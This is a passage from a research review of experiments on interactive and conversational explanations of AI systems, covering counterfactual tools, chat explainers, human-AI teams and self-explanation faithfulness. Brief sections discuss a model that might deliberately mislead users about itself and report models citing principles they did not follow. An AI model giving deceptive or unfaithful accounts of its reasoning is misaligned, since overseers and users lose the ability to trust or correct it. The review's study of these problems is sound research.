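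People who used the mixed method predicted more actions than people who relied on the algorithm, for all three robots and on both kinds of question. The difference was largest for the recycling robot (90% against 68%). Across all three robots, however, the choice of method had no statistically significant effect on predictions (p = 0.17) or on knowledge of the robots' goals (p = 0.22). If all three methods taught equally well, differences at least this large would still occur by chance in about 17% and 22% of such experiments, and researchers usually require less than 5%.

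The result for the recycling robot looks stronger than this, but it comes from only eight people per method. Their scores had standard deviations of about 13 and 20 points, so the standard error of the difference is roughly √((13² + 20²)/8) ≈ 8.4 points. The 22-point gap is 2.6 times that, which would be fairly good evidence from a single comparison. But three robots and three pairs of methods allow nine comparisons, and the largest of nine differences can easily look impressive by chance.

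Qian and Unhelkar write in their abstract that the results suggest interactive teaching can reduce the time people need to build accurate mental models, and that people prefer it. The study supports the second claim, since the method had a significant, if borderline, effect on how people rated the experience (p = 0.049). It doesn't directly support the first, because the results include no learning times. In their conclusion, they go further and state that interactivity improves understanding. The scores point in that direction, but with 24 participants they don't establish it.

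An equal number of examples also does not guarantee equal information. The algorithm's examples came in runs of five consecutive steps, so several could show a robot repeating the same move across open ground. Someone setting up her own scenes could make all 25 different. The algorithm-only group also learned from an earlier teaching algorithm by Huang and colleagues, whereas the mixed method used the researchers' own, which had done better in tests with simulated users. Some of the mixed method's advantage may therefore come from a better teaching algorithm rather than from interaction.

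People who chose all their own scenes did about as well as those who used the mixed method. Qian and Unhelkar suggest that users know their own gaps better than the teaching program's model can predict, which fits the Bayesian account of choosing examples. One participant said it would be easy to click through the teacher's examples without paying attention.

### When everyone can get the same information

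Kölmel and colleagues designed their experiment to compare different kinds of interactivity while keeping the information equal. To their knowledge, nobody had done this before. They argue that in many earlier comparisons, interactive users learned more about the program simply because they saw more information.

In one experiment, 64 students of technical subjects spent 30 minutes with a program that sorted cases into two classes. Each case consisted of five numbers, labelled only A to E so that participants could not rely on existing beliefs about loans or grades. A, B and C determined the correct class, while D and E were related to each other but had no effect on it. Participants could select any of ten cases and press a button to see ten counterfactual explanations of how it could have ended up in the other class. They could request new sets as often as they liked.

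The groups differed only in who controlled the settings. One group had five sliders that made each number more or less likely to change in the counterfactuals, or excluded it. By excluding A and B, for instance, a person could hold them constant and see how far C had to move to reverse the decision. For a second group, the computer moved the sliders at random each time. The third group's settings never changed.

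| | Fixed settings | Random settings | User's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases selected plus sets requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |
| Seconds per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |
| Understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |
| Frustration | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |

People who controlled the settings explored twice as much as those with fixed settings but learned no more. The test covered which numbers influenced the result, how the program would classify new cases, and which change would reverse a decision. Differences between the groups were well within what chance would produce. People with fixed settings rated their own understanding highest, significantly above those with sliders, although the test did not show that they understood more. Satisfaction with the explanations was about the same in all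 three groups.

With only about 21 people per group, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of controlling the settings, compared with fixed settings, runs from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 0.6. A gain as large as the one in the admissions study, which was between 1.3 and 1.5 points when rescaled to a ten-point test, is therefore unlikely here. Kölmel and colleagues acknowledge, though, that the task was simple and most people did well on it, which left less room for improvement.

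The study tested whether control over the settings adds anything for people who can already ask for more examples, and in this task it did not. This does not show that interaction teaches nothing, because no group was given only a static explanation. Even people with fixed settings chose which cases to look at and could request unlimited new counterfactuals, so by most definitions their explanations were interactive too.

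The two studies also differed in what participants controlled. In the admissions study, they changed an applicant's attributes and saw what the program decided, whereas here they changed how the computer searched for counterfactuals and had to infer the program's behaviour from the results. (Kölmel and colleagues describe the earlier study as if its sliders had set the weights in an explanation, but they changed the applicants' attributes.) Testing a guess directly is easier than steering a search, and may well teach more.

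People using the sliders excluded a number about a third of the time, compared with 14% under the random settings. Kölmel and colleagues interpret this as a way to manage complexity, because fewer changing numbers are easier to keep track of. People whose settings changed at random spent the longest on each case, possibly because they were looking for a reason for the changes.

### Evidence from later studies

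None of the more recent studies repeats the admissions experiment directly, but some bear on the role of information. Kölmel and colleagues cite an experiment that Bove and colleagues published in 2023, in which people who explored several counterfactuals understood a loan program better than people who explored just one. Evidently, more examples can teach people more even when both groups are exploring. Kölmel and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Suffian and colleagues, in which counterfactuals with interactive user feedback led to better objective understanding, satisfaction and trust than counterfactuals without it. If a user's feedback causes the program to produce new examples, that gain could also come partly from extra information.

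*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) studies chat-based explanations while giving all participants nearly the same information. Everyone uses the same dashboard for predicting bike rentals, and the only difference is whether they get help from a fixed set of questions and answers or from interactive support.

Some of the earlier gains are more doubtful than others. In the admissions study, extra information and extra time could both have contributed to the gain, although the bar charts suggest that information does not account for all of it. In the robot study, the groups had the same number of examples, but the examples were not equally useful, and the gain itself was uncertain. Extra information does not guarantee a gain, however, because the people who explored insurance prices had more of it and scored no higher on the questions they were asked.

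A yoked version of the admissions experiment, in which one person changes applicants' attributes and another watches a recording of the session, would help to settle the question. Because both would get the same information and time, those factors could not explain any difference in their scores, but the other disadvantages of watching someone else's choices still could.

### The cost in time and effort

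Interactive explanations take longer to use. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, people in the interactive conditions took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the rest, and their decisions were no better. A loan officer who checks 50 applications a day would lose more than four hours if each one took five minutes longer. The extra time matters much less if she explores the program for an hour during training and then works without the sliders.

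Time spent also doesn't necessarily reflect effort. In the study by Kölmel and colleagues, people given random settings spent the most time on each case but reported the least frustration. People with their own sliders moved through cases fastest and reported the most frustration and mental demand. They had to learn what the sliders did while trying to understand the program, and the first task probably took some effort away from the second.

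Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, saw a similar problem with explanations of images. They showed 24 people mock-ups of a program that identified birds. In the static versions, a picture or chart showed which parts of the bird had mattered. Interactive versions let people hide the less important parts, point at a part to see its name or location, or edit the bird. They could turn a red wing blue, for example, and see how the prediction and explanation changed. Participants rated the editable version as containing the most information, and half found it overwhelming. Their ratings of how well each version helped them understand the program did not differ significantly, and the study did not test whether they could predict its decisions.

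Six features of each bird had two options, so there were 2⁶ = 64 possible birds. In 61 of 72 trials, people made one change at a time and undid it before trying the next. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of each feature, but it covers only the original bird and six variants. A person who never combines two changes can't discover that a blue wing matters only when the beak is also different. Participants preferred being able to point at a part of the bird, although pointing didn't change the underlying explanation.

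Several of the researchers propose giving users more guidance. Liu and colleagues suggest that a program could offer counterfactuals automatically, since users may struggle to think of good ones. Kölmel and colleagues recommend sensible default settings and short notes on what each control can help test. But users may not want to give up too much control. Three quarters of the participants in Qian and Unhelkar's study wanted a mix of their own examples and the teacher's, and wanted to decide the proportions themselves.

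## Experiments with conversation about a decision

Sliders and editable profiles help only people who can think of a useful change to try. In a conversation, people can say what puzzles them, even if it is the explanation itself. Experiments suggest that asking questions helps people learn, but the clearest gains came when a human expert wrote the answers or when users picked from a short list of questions. When a language model wrote the answers in a loan experiment, people became more willing to accept bad advice.

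### How a conversational explainer works

Most conversational explainers match a question to a method for explaining the decision, run that method, and put the result into a sentence. Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, built one for a program that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Its questions included these:

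| Question | How the explainer finds the answer |
|---|---|
| Which details mattered most for this person? | It fits a simple model to the program's behaviour on similar cases and reports the weights |
| What would have to be different to switch the prediction? | It searches for changes that reverse the prediction (a counterfactual explanation) |
| How much could change without switching it? | It looks for conditions that are enough to keep the prediction the same |
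| What if only this detail were different? | It runs the program again with that detail changed |

Users clicked on questions instead of typing them. To recognise typed questions the way the earlier system TalkToModel does, the researchers would have had to process about 40,000 phrases for each new dataset.

A language model can now match a user's question to an explanation method. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) connected GPT-4 to five explanation methods for a loan program. Users could type any question, and GPT-4 chose a method and turned its output into prose.

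A language model can also write the whole explanation from data about the decision. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Your Agent*, did this for a simulated rescue team of an engineer who clears rubble and a medic who treats victims in a building with 20 rooms. The researchers first trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate each agent. For every move, they gave the language model the tests that the tree had applied and asked it to explain the move. In an example from the smaller study that preceded this one, *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), a user asked why the medic had ignored a victim in room (2, 2). The model answered that the victim did not appear among the tests, which suggested that saving the victim had not been part of the medic's reasons.

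Without such data, a language model assumes the agent is doing what would be sensible. Some of the agents explored every room before clearing any rubble. In situations where this strategy looked the same as clearing rubble immediately, the model's explanations identified it 90% of the time when the model was given the tree's tests, and never when it wasn't.

In all three designs the explainer describes another system, so a person can in principle check its answers against that system's behaviour. The answers can be wrong because the tree only approximates the agent, or because the language model misreads the tree or adds to it. When someone asks a chatbot to explain its own answer, the explanation usually has no tree or list of weights to draw on. The model generates a reason the same way it generates other text, and the reason may not describe what produced the answer.

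### Questions to a hidden expert

In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2023) tested what conversation could achieve with a very good explainer. They showed 120 university students and staff explanations of how neural networks classify photographs. Half then typed questions to what they believed was an automatic system, but a human expert wrote the replies. The control group reread the explanations for 15 minutes, the average length of a conversation.

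The test used five photographs. For each one, three networks gave the same label, such as "Siamese cat", and participants chose the network they thought would be most accurate on new photographs. They could tell the networks apart only by the explanations, which highlighted the parts of the picture that had influenced the label. A network that relied on the cat's head and body was a better choice than one that relied partly on the background. Some participants saw highlights made with LIME, and others saw heatmaps made with another method, Grad-CAM. The table gives the share of correct choices, which would be 0.33 with guessing.

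| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, conversation | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| LIME, rereading | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Grad-CAM, conversation | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM, rereading | 0.81 | 0.79 |

With both methods, the conversation group improved by 0.12 more than the control group. This is a moderate effect, equal to about 0.6 of a question on a five-question test, or roughly 0.6 standard deviations of the initial scores. People who first scored close to chance therefore gained as much as people who first scored high. The participants came from many disciplines, including 55 from the humanities and 16 from engineering, but the results do not show whether the humanities students gained more.

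People's ratings of their own understanding did not reliably reflect these scores. Before the conversations, the LIME and Grad-CAM groups rated their understanding similarly, at 4.03 and 4.17 out of 7, although the Grad-CAM group chose correctly more than twice as often. Both ratings rose by about 1.3 points afterwards.

The two groups spent similar amounts of time but did not have the same information. Participants who talked with experts asked 397 questions, 180 of them about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model is or what an explanation method is for, while those who were rereading had nobody to ask. A good written introduction to the subject might have closed some of the gap between the groups.

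But the writer would have had to know what to include, and Zhang, Yang and Li admit that they often could not have anticipated the questions. Several participants took the heatmap literally and thought that the network measured temperature, and one was puzzled because "the animal isn't generating heat". Others believed that the network used the explanation method to classify the picture. This is good evidence for Miller's view that an explainer learns what to explain from the listener's questions.

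The experiment is weaker evidence of whether people came to understand the networks. The researchers chose photographs for which the best network had the most sensible highlights, so participants mainly needed to read the highlights correctly. Someone could do that and still fail to predict how a network would label a new photograph.

### Choosing from a list of questions

Mindlin and colleagues did use a prediction test, and they came closer to giving both groups the same information. One group clicked on questions about the income program and read the answers in a chat window. The other group received a written report containing all the answers, so the people asking questions had no information that the report's readers lacked.

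Participants first guessed how the program would classify a set of people, which measured their intuition. They then studied other cases with the explanations, and after each case predicted the program's output for a slightly altered version. Finally, they predicted the program's outputs for the original set again, without explanations.

The people who had asked questions did better in the final test. The researchers used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks everyone's scores, and reported U ≈ 1003 for groups of 54 and 53 people. This gives an effect size. If one picks a person at random from each group, the chance that the one who asked questions has the higher score is

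1 − 1003/(54 × 53) ≈ 0.65

where a tie counts as half. If asking questions made no difference, it would be 0.5. The reported p-value of about 0.004 seems to come from a one-sided test, but a two-sided test would still give roughly 0.008. The groups did not differ significantly in their initial intuition, in the predictions they made straight after each explanation, or in how well they thought they understood the program.

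Extra information cannot explain this gain, so the result is better evidence that interaction helps than the admissions experiment is. Extra time remains a possible explanation, because Mindlin and colleagues give the median duration for all participants (26 minutes) but not for each group. The readers may also have found a full report overwhelming, in which case a shorter one might have worked as well as a conversation.

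The result also applies only to fairly attentive people. The analysis kept 107 of the 200 participants, excluding those who did not finish, failed attention checks or rushed. It also excluded people who justified their final answers with "Work Life Balance", an irrelevant detail that the explanations always ranked last. Some of those people may have paid attention but misunderstood, and removing them makes both groups look better than they were.

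The researchers compared the 15 people in the question group who improved most with 15 who did not improve at all. Those who improved asked more questions, and they usually asked which details mattered most before asking what would happen if a particular detail changed. The others more often went straight to particular details and stopped sooner. A general overview may help people choose better questions later, as the theory of self-directed learning would suggest, or keener participants may have both asked more and learned more. Both groups rated the questions about changing one detail as the least useful, although the people who improved most had relied on them heavily.

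### Follow-up questions about surprising moves

People may not need a conversation when a system does what they expect. In the rescue study by Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 10 people read explanations of agents' moves and then had five minutes to question the language model. They gave 40 responses about whether the questions had helped. Most said the initial explanation was enough when the agent cleared rubble or treated victims as soon as it found them, but they found follow-up questions helpful when it explored the whole building first. The earlier study produced the same pattern with 5 people and 20 responses, and the researchers described its results as exploratory.

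The pattern fits Miller's account, in which people start looking for an explanation when something surprises them. But the samples are very small, and nobody tested whether the people who asked questions could predict the agent's next move any better.

Their judgement of what was helpful may also be unreliable. In a separate part of the later study, 40 people compared pairs of explanations and chose the more helpful one. About half of the explanations written from a sample of the agent's past moves, without the decision tree, contained invented facts or faulty reasoning. People liked the flawed explanations as much as the sound ones. Someone who asks about a surprising move may be especially likely to believe a false answer, because she has no explanation of her own to compare it with.

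The same study shows that a correct prediction does not guarantee a correct explanation. Some agents followed a fixed route, ignoring both victims and rubble. Given a sample of their past moves, the language model used the north–south pattern to predict more than half of their next moves, but it never identified why they moved that way.

### Overreliance on conversational assistants

An assistant that answers questions well may also be more persuasive when the system it explains is wrong. Gaole He and colleagues asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from a program that was right 70% of the time. One group received only the advice. A second could also open explanations in a dashboard's tabs, and a third could request the same explanations in a chat by pressing buttons. A fourth used a version of this chat that also compared their reasons with the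 program's. A fifth could type questions to GPT-4.

The table's first column of figures covers cases where the person was wrong at first and the program was right, and the second covers the reverse.

| Group | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice | Final accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 |
| Chat with buttons | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 |
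| Chat comparing reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 |

Explanations made people more willing to follow the program whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy hardly changed, and every group did worse on average than the program alone. Much of the overreliance came from having any explanation at all, since the dashboard already halved people's resistance to wrong advice. The chat with GPT-4 was significantly worse than the dashboard, but the chats with buttons were not. These percentages are rough, because each person had at most three chances to resist wrong advice.

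The results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that conversation gave people a better understanding than the dashboard. Self-rated understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the button chats, and on the one objective measure the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations. That measure compared the three details a participant named as most important with the program's ranking. It seems to use the details that influenced the participant's decision, so someone who understood the program but disagreed with it would also score badly. Disagreement is unlikely to explain the GPT-4 group's low score, since their final decisions matched the program's advice 89% of the time.

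He et al. attribute the overreliance to an illusion of explanatory depth, which a fluent conversation may strengthen. Participants who felt they understood the program better did tend to rely on it too much. But the GPT-4 group also spent almost three times as long on the study as the group with no explanations, so participants may have accepted the advice because they were tired.

The chat that compared people's reasons with the program's was based on Miller's proposal that a system should supply evidence about the user's own ideas. It did not significantly reduce overreliance, although Le, Miller and colleagues had found a reduction. One possible reason is that the chat still gave people the program's recommendation, which Miller had suggested leaving out.

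The findings of Mindlin and colleagues conflict with these less than they seem to, because their readers received a fixed report, whereas dashboard users could already choose which explanation to open. People may learn more because they can choose, and the chat window itself may add little.

### A model that teaches people about itself

In these experiments the user had to think of the questions. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose "agentic interpretability", in which the language model takes more of the initiative. Over a conversation of several turns, the model infers what the user knows and uses this to teach the user about itself. They contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model from outside or look at its internal workings.

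One of their hypothetical examples is a chess tutor built on a very strong chess-playing language model:

1. The model talks to the player and infers that she understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play.
2. It picks one of its own chess ideas that is slightly beyond what she can manage alone. The idea may have no human name, so the model gives it a label.
3. It explains the idea in stages and sets puzzles designed for her, and she asks questions along the way.
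4. Her answers reveal what she has misunderstood, and the model adjusts its picture of her and its next explanation.
5. To test her, an examiner shows her new positions and asks whether the model would apply the idea there.

The last step is a prediction test. If nobody can establish how the model would classify a position, Kim and colleagues suggest checking whether the player's rating improves, though this would measure her chess skill more than her understanding of the model.

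The proposal could overcome a limitation of Qian and Unhelkar's robot-teaching program, which could only choose among 25 guesses that its designers had supplied. A user can tell a language model in her own words what she expects it to do. The model might also correct beliefs that she would never have questioned. But the paper is a position paper and does not report an experiment showing that people learn more this way.

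Much of the paper deals with objections. Users differ, and a model may respond very differently to slightly different wording, so two people who ask about the same behaviour may come away with different accounts of it. Researchers will also struggle to repeat an experiment in which the user's replies help to produce the explanation. Kim and colleagues accept these objections and suggest using language models to play the user during development, which is quick and cheap. They would then judge the finished method by whether real people can predict the model's behaviour or complete a task.

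A conversation also leaves no fixed explanation for other people to examine, unlike a heatmap or a list of weights. One proposed solution is for the model to write a summary at the end. This would help people compare what they learned, but the summary would come from the same model, so it would not be an independent check.

A more serious problem is that a model might mislead the user on purpose. Kim and colleagues concede that conversation may then be the wrong tool, and that inspective methods suit high-stakes safety work better. They still see a use for conversation in "open-model surgery", where researchers would switch off or strengthen parts of the model while it explained what it was doing, much as surgeons talk to a patient during awake brain surgery. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with changes the researchers could see.

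Even an honest model may be unable to explain itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that models have little insight into why they do well at some tasks and badly at others, and compare them to native speakers who cannot state the rules of their own grammar. They reply that the user and the model can find out together. The user proposes a case, the model responds, and both can use the result. The evidence then comes from what the model does, and its explanations serve mainly as suggestions about what to try.

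### How faithful self-explanations are

Researchers cannot directly compare a model's stated reason with the process that produced its answer, so they look for mismatches between its explanations and its behaviour. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example. A model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and explains its judgement by saying that this seems generous. The researchers then add the word "secretly" before "stayed late". If the judgement changes but the new explanation doesn't mention the secrecy, the explanation is unfaithful because it omits something that affected the judgement.

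Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that inserted words can produce irrelevant or unnatural cases. They used pairs of real records instead, such as two heart patients who differed in at most two details. A language model judged one patient and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

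gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors were right 75% of the time without explanations and 82% with them, the gain would be 0.07/0.25 = 0.28. A gain of 1 would mean explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean they misled the predictors overall.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. In the best cases, explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. A model's own explanation helped more than one written by another model that had given the same answer, even if the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some access to information about themselves that an outsider lacks, which is one reason to ask a model about itself. Larger commercial models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

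Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second case wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had a car stay on course and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. It cited a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it had the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. Someone who read the explanation would have learned a rule that the model did not follow. Asking the model about its principles might only produce more misleading explanations, but giving it the reversed case in a new conversation would show that it does not follow the rule.

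The researchers think models mostly have trouble describing how they use the most relevant details, so such cases need not mean that models hide their biases. When the task was to predict people's incomes, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading if the two people differed in education, while differences in sex, race or age had almost no effect.

The predictors in this study were language models, and each read a single written explanation. People might gain less from the same text, or more if they could ask questions about it. An explanation can also help someone predict a model's answers without describing how the model reached them.

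Other researchers doubt that current tests can settle the matter. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) states that self-explanations are unlikely to come from genuine introspection, and that asking for an explanation may itself change a model's decision. Models can also give different answers to the same input, so an apparent contradiction between an explanation and a later answer may be partly due to chance. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that every test of faithfulness is indirect, and that conclusions can vary with the task and the model.

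The question becomes harder when several models contribute to one decision. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which one agent makes a plan, another uses external software, and both draw on a shared memory. A small error in the plan can spread through all the later steps. If a user asks the agent that took the final action why it did so, even a perfectly faithful answer may leave out the error, because a different agent made it.

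## Experiments in which people and AI share a task

When a person shares a task with an AI partner, misjudging it hurts her results. In a game, for instance, a misleading hint loses her points. Researchers have measured how well such teams perform, how much people like their AI partners and, less often, how accurately people can describe or predict them. Results on these measures often differ. In one experiment, the display that best helped people predict a virtual robot did not make human-robot teams any faster.

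### A word game with an unreliable partner

Players in the experiments by Gero and colleagues received no explanation of how WordBot chose its hints, so whatever they learned came from playing. In the smaller study, 11 people recruited from IBM thought aloud as they played, alone or in pairs. They guessed the secret word in five games and gave the hints in five others. The researchers sorted 100 of the players' remarks by theme. The most common theme was reactions to unexpected moves, with 18 remarks. In another 7, players wished for an explanation.

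One player was confused to see "chill" and "hectic" in the same game. WordBot sometimes gives antonyms as hints, so such a pair can make sense once the player knows the word. Some players assumed that every odd hint had a reason and kept justifying the hints, even when reviewing a game in which they had plainly been useless. Others immediately blamed the program and were slow to admit that they might have misread it. Players often changed their minds about WordBot when the game revealed the word. Surprise made people revise their mental models, as Miller would expect, but players who found justifications for bad hints made their models less accurate.

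In the larger study, 89 people played 5 or 10 rounds online as guessers, then rated statements about how WordBot worked. Playing 10 rounds instead of 5 made no significant difference to any of their answers. Gero and colleagues also compared the more successful half of the players with the rest. Higher numbers in the table mean stronger agreement, and only the first three differences were statistically significant.

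| Statement about WordBot | Winners | Losers | What WordBot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusts hints after wrong guesses | 3.9 | 4.6 | Rarely |
| Remembers earlier rounds | 3.6 | 4.4 | Never |
| Gives many antonyms | 3.5 | 4.6 | 11% of the time |
| Gives many synonyms | 5.0 | 5.1 | 29% of the time |
| Knows about pop culture | 3.7 | 4.3 | Knows nothing |
| Knows about places | 4.2 | 4.8 | Knows little |
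| Knows about food | 4.4 | 4.8 | Knows a fair amount |

Gero and colleagues conclude that winners had more accurate mental models and that losers overestimated the program. But losers agreed more with all seven statements in the table, including the true ones, so they may just have been more inclined to agree with any statement. Most of the statements describe an ability that WordBot lacks or barely has, so people with that inclination would seem to misunderstand it. Including some statements worded the opposite way, such as "WordBot forgets earlier rounds", would have helped to separate the two explanations.

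Even if winners understood WordBot better, the reason would be unclear, because the researchers could not assign people to win. A player who realises that WordBot ignores her wrong guesses may guess better because she stops trying to steer it. A player who keeps losing may start looking for patterns that aren't there. People who are good at word games may also be better at noticing how a partner plays.

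Players also differ in what they do with a surprise. Villareale, Harteveld and Zhu (2022), in *I Want To See How Smart This AI Really Is*, watched ten pairs of students play a drawing game against a neural network. One student drew a secret word, and the other had to guess it before the network did. Some players built on what they had noticed in earlier rounds, while others reacted to each round separately. The network was an opponent rather than a partner, but reacting to each round separately might help explain the result with WordBot, since players who do this have little to gain from playing ten rounds.

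### Learning when a teammate errs

People also learn a partner's weaknesses faster when those weaknesses are simple and consistent. If a program that inspects machine parts misjudges every small blue part and nothing else, a colleague can learn this from a handful of mistakes and check those parts herself. The pattern is harder to learn if the program also misjudges large red parts with two holes, and harder still if it misjudges small blue parts only half the time.

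In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal and colleagues (2019) varied an AI teammate's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) report in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* that people understood the teammate less well as its error boundary became more complex and more random. Villareale and colleagues add that teams performed better when people could easily tell the teammate's successes from its errors. Bansal and colleagues inferred what people understood from whether they accepted or declined the AI's advice, which is practical but does not show what pattern, if any, a person had in mind.

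WordBot's errors are of the random kind. A player who has noticed that its hints about places are worse than its hints about food (35% bad against 11%) still cannot tell which hint about a place to ignore. The difference also takes a long time to notice. If a player sees *n* hints of each kind and can recognise the bad ones afterwards, the standard error of the difference she observes is

√((0.35 × 0.65 + 0.11 × 0.89)/n) ≈ √(0.325/n)

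The true difference of 0.24 is twice this error when n is about 23, so she would need roughly 23 hints about places and 23 about food to distinguish the pattern from chance. A person who played 10 rounds of five guesses each saw at most about 50 hints across all topics. Winners and losers did not differ significantly in their beliefs about WordBot's knowledge, and Gero and colleagues suggest that players may not have seen enough of WordBot.

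Kelly and colleagues tracked people's beliefs about an AI system for longer. They had 203 people online answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of a counterpart, which was either an AI system or another person. Two thirds of them then saw both true scores. The researchers matched the AI systems to the human counterparts on each topic, so both had about the same strengths and weaknesses. Participants could earn a bonus for accurate estimates of their counterpart's score.

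People who received no feedback expected an AI system to answer 3.0 more questions correctly per set than they did themselves, and another person to answer 0.8 more. Those who received feedback adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. After all 16 sets, they still rated accurate AI systems about 0.6 questions above equally accurate people.

Participants were worse at learning which topics the AI was good at. People paired with a weak AI system soon lowered their estimates of its ability on all four topics, including maths and video games, where their first estimates were already too low. Their later estimates varied by topic, but much less than the AI's scores did. Most seem to have expected a system that was bad at one topic to be bad at the others, and to have expected this less of human counterparts.

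To test whether people distinguished between topics, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing in which a score depends on ability minus difficulty. One version of their model assumed that people credited the AI with a single ability, and another allowed a separate ability for each of the four topics. They used both versions to predict each participant's last four estimates. When the paper's logarithms are converted to probabilities, the single-ability version gave a person's actual estimate a typical probability of about 16% and the four-ability version about 18%, compared with 8% for picking at random from the 13 possible scores. People evidently had some sense of where the AI was strong, but allowing for it improved the predictions only slightly.

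These participants were not really teammates, because they answered separately and had no joint score. They also learned only the AI's total for each set. A partner who sees every answer has much more information and may learn faster.

### Explanations during a quiz

Quizbowl is a trivia game popular with American students. Each question is a series of clues that run from obscure to easy, and a player can buzz at any word to interrupt and answer. A correct answer earns 10 points, and interrupting with a wrong answer loses 5. *What can AI do for me?* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes an experiment in which a computer teammate updated its guesses every four words, and the human decided when to buzz and what to answer.

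The computer could explain its guesses in three ways. It could list its ten best guesses with a score for each, show passages from its training material that matched the question, or highlight the words in the question that pointed to its top guess. Feng and Boyd-Graber randomly turned each display on or off for every question, which gave eight combinations, including no displays. They chose a fairly simple program whose displays came directly from its calculations, so that the explanations would be faithful to how it worked.

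After excluding people who had answered very few questions, the researchers had data from 30 experts (quizbowl enthusiasts), who answered 1,983 questions, and 30 novices, who answered 600. Highlighting was the most useful single display for experts, and the matching passages were the most useful for novices. Seeing both together helped experts further but not novices, perhaps because novices had too much to read while the clues kept coming.

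Novices also trusted the computer too much. Without its help, they buzzed much later than the experts, but with the displays they buzzed at about the same point while remaining less accurate. The experts were better at ignoring bad suggestions, though the difference may be partly because they competed against each other while the novices played without opponents.

An increase in correct answers does not show that players understood the computer. One question described an essay by someone who had refused to pay a poll tax during the Mexican-American War. The computer's evidence was a passage saying that Thoreau had done this. Three experts who saw the passage correctly answered *Civil Disobedience* before the question was half over, while nobody without it answered correctly until 72% of the way through. The passage helped because it was about Thoreau, and it would have helped just as much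 if players had read it in an encyclopedia, so a player could use it without learning when the computer tends to be wrong.

On a question about Copernicus, the computer had the right answer, but its evidence contained a confusing "not", and three experts rejected the suggestion. Feng and Boyd-Graber acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of any improvement came from players using a particular explanation, and they suggest tracking players' eyes. Eye tracking would still not show what players had learned about the computer. That would require testing whether they could predict its behavior.

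### Choosing and muting AI teammates

Players in tournaments held in June 2025 had more chances to act on what they had learned about particular AI systems. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) analysed 24 games, some played in person and the rest online. The players were 23 experienced quizbowlers in nine teams. Before each round, every team picked two AI teammates from a pool. There were 16 AI agents in all, with nicknames such as "Magicarp", and players began with no information about how good the agents were.

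AI teammates could buzz on the opening question of each cycle. If one kept buzzing with wrong answers, the humans could mute it for the rest of the game. After a clue about a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

The team that won the opening question earned a three-part bonus question. The humans first agreed on an answer, then saw two AI teammates' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and finally chose the team's answer. This order lets researchers compare what people knew before and after they saw the AI teammates' answers.

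| Answer to bonus questions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Humans' first answer | 42.8% |
| Answer of an AI teammate picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two AI answers, chosen with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than they would have by always picking whichever AI teammate was right, because they also kept their own correct answers when both AI teammates were wrong.

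Other results bear more directly on what players learned about the AI agents. Teams tended to pick the better agents, although with only eight agents in each tournament, the correlation between draft order and overall points was significant only in person. Eight of the nine teams gained points by muting. The researchers estimated that the teams together captured 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight, but teams chose the best moment to mute only 9% of the time. They usually muted too late, after the agent's mistakes had lost them points. When they muted too early, it was by almost ten questions on average, apparently because a few bad answers had put them off a useful agent.

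The strongest sign of learning comes from bonus questions on which the AI teammates disagreed. The share of these on which teams picked the right teammate rose from 27% to 75% over the rounds. Gor and colleagues argue that teams were learning to tell good AI answers from bad ones. That is plausible, but other things changed between rounds too. The questions had a different theme in each game, and some themes suit AI agents better than others. The tournaments also ended in knockout matches, so part of the increase may have come from weaker teams being eliminated before the last rounds.

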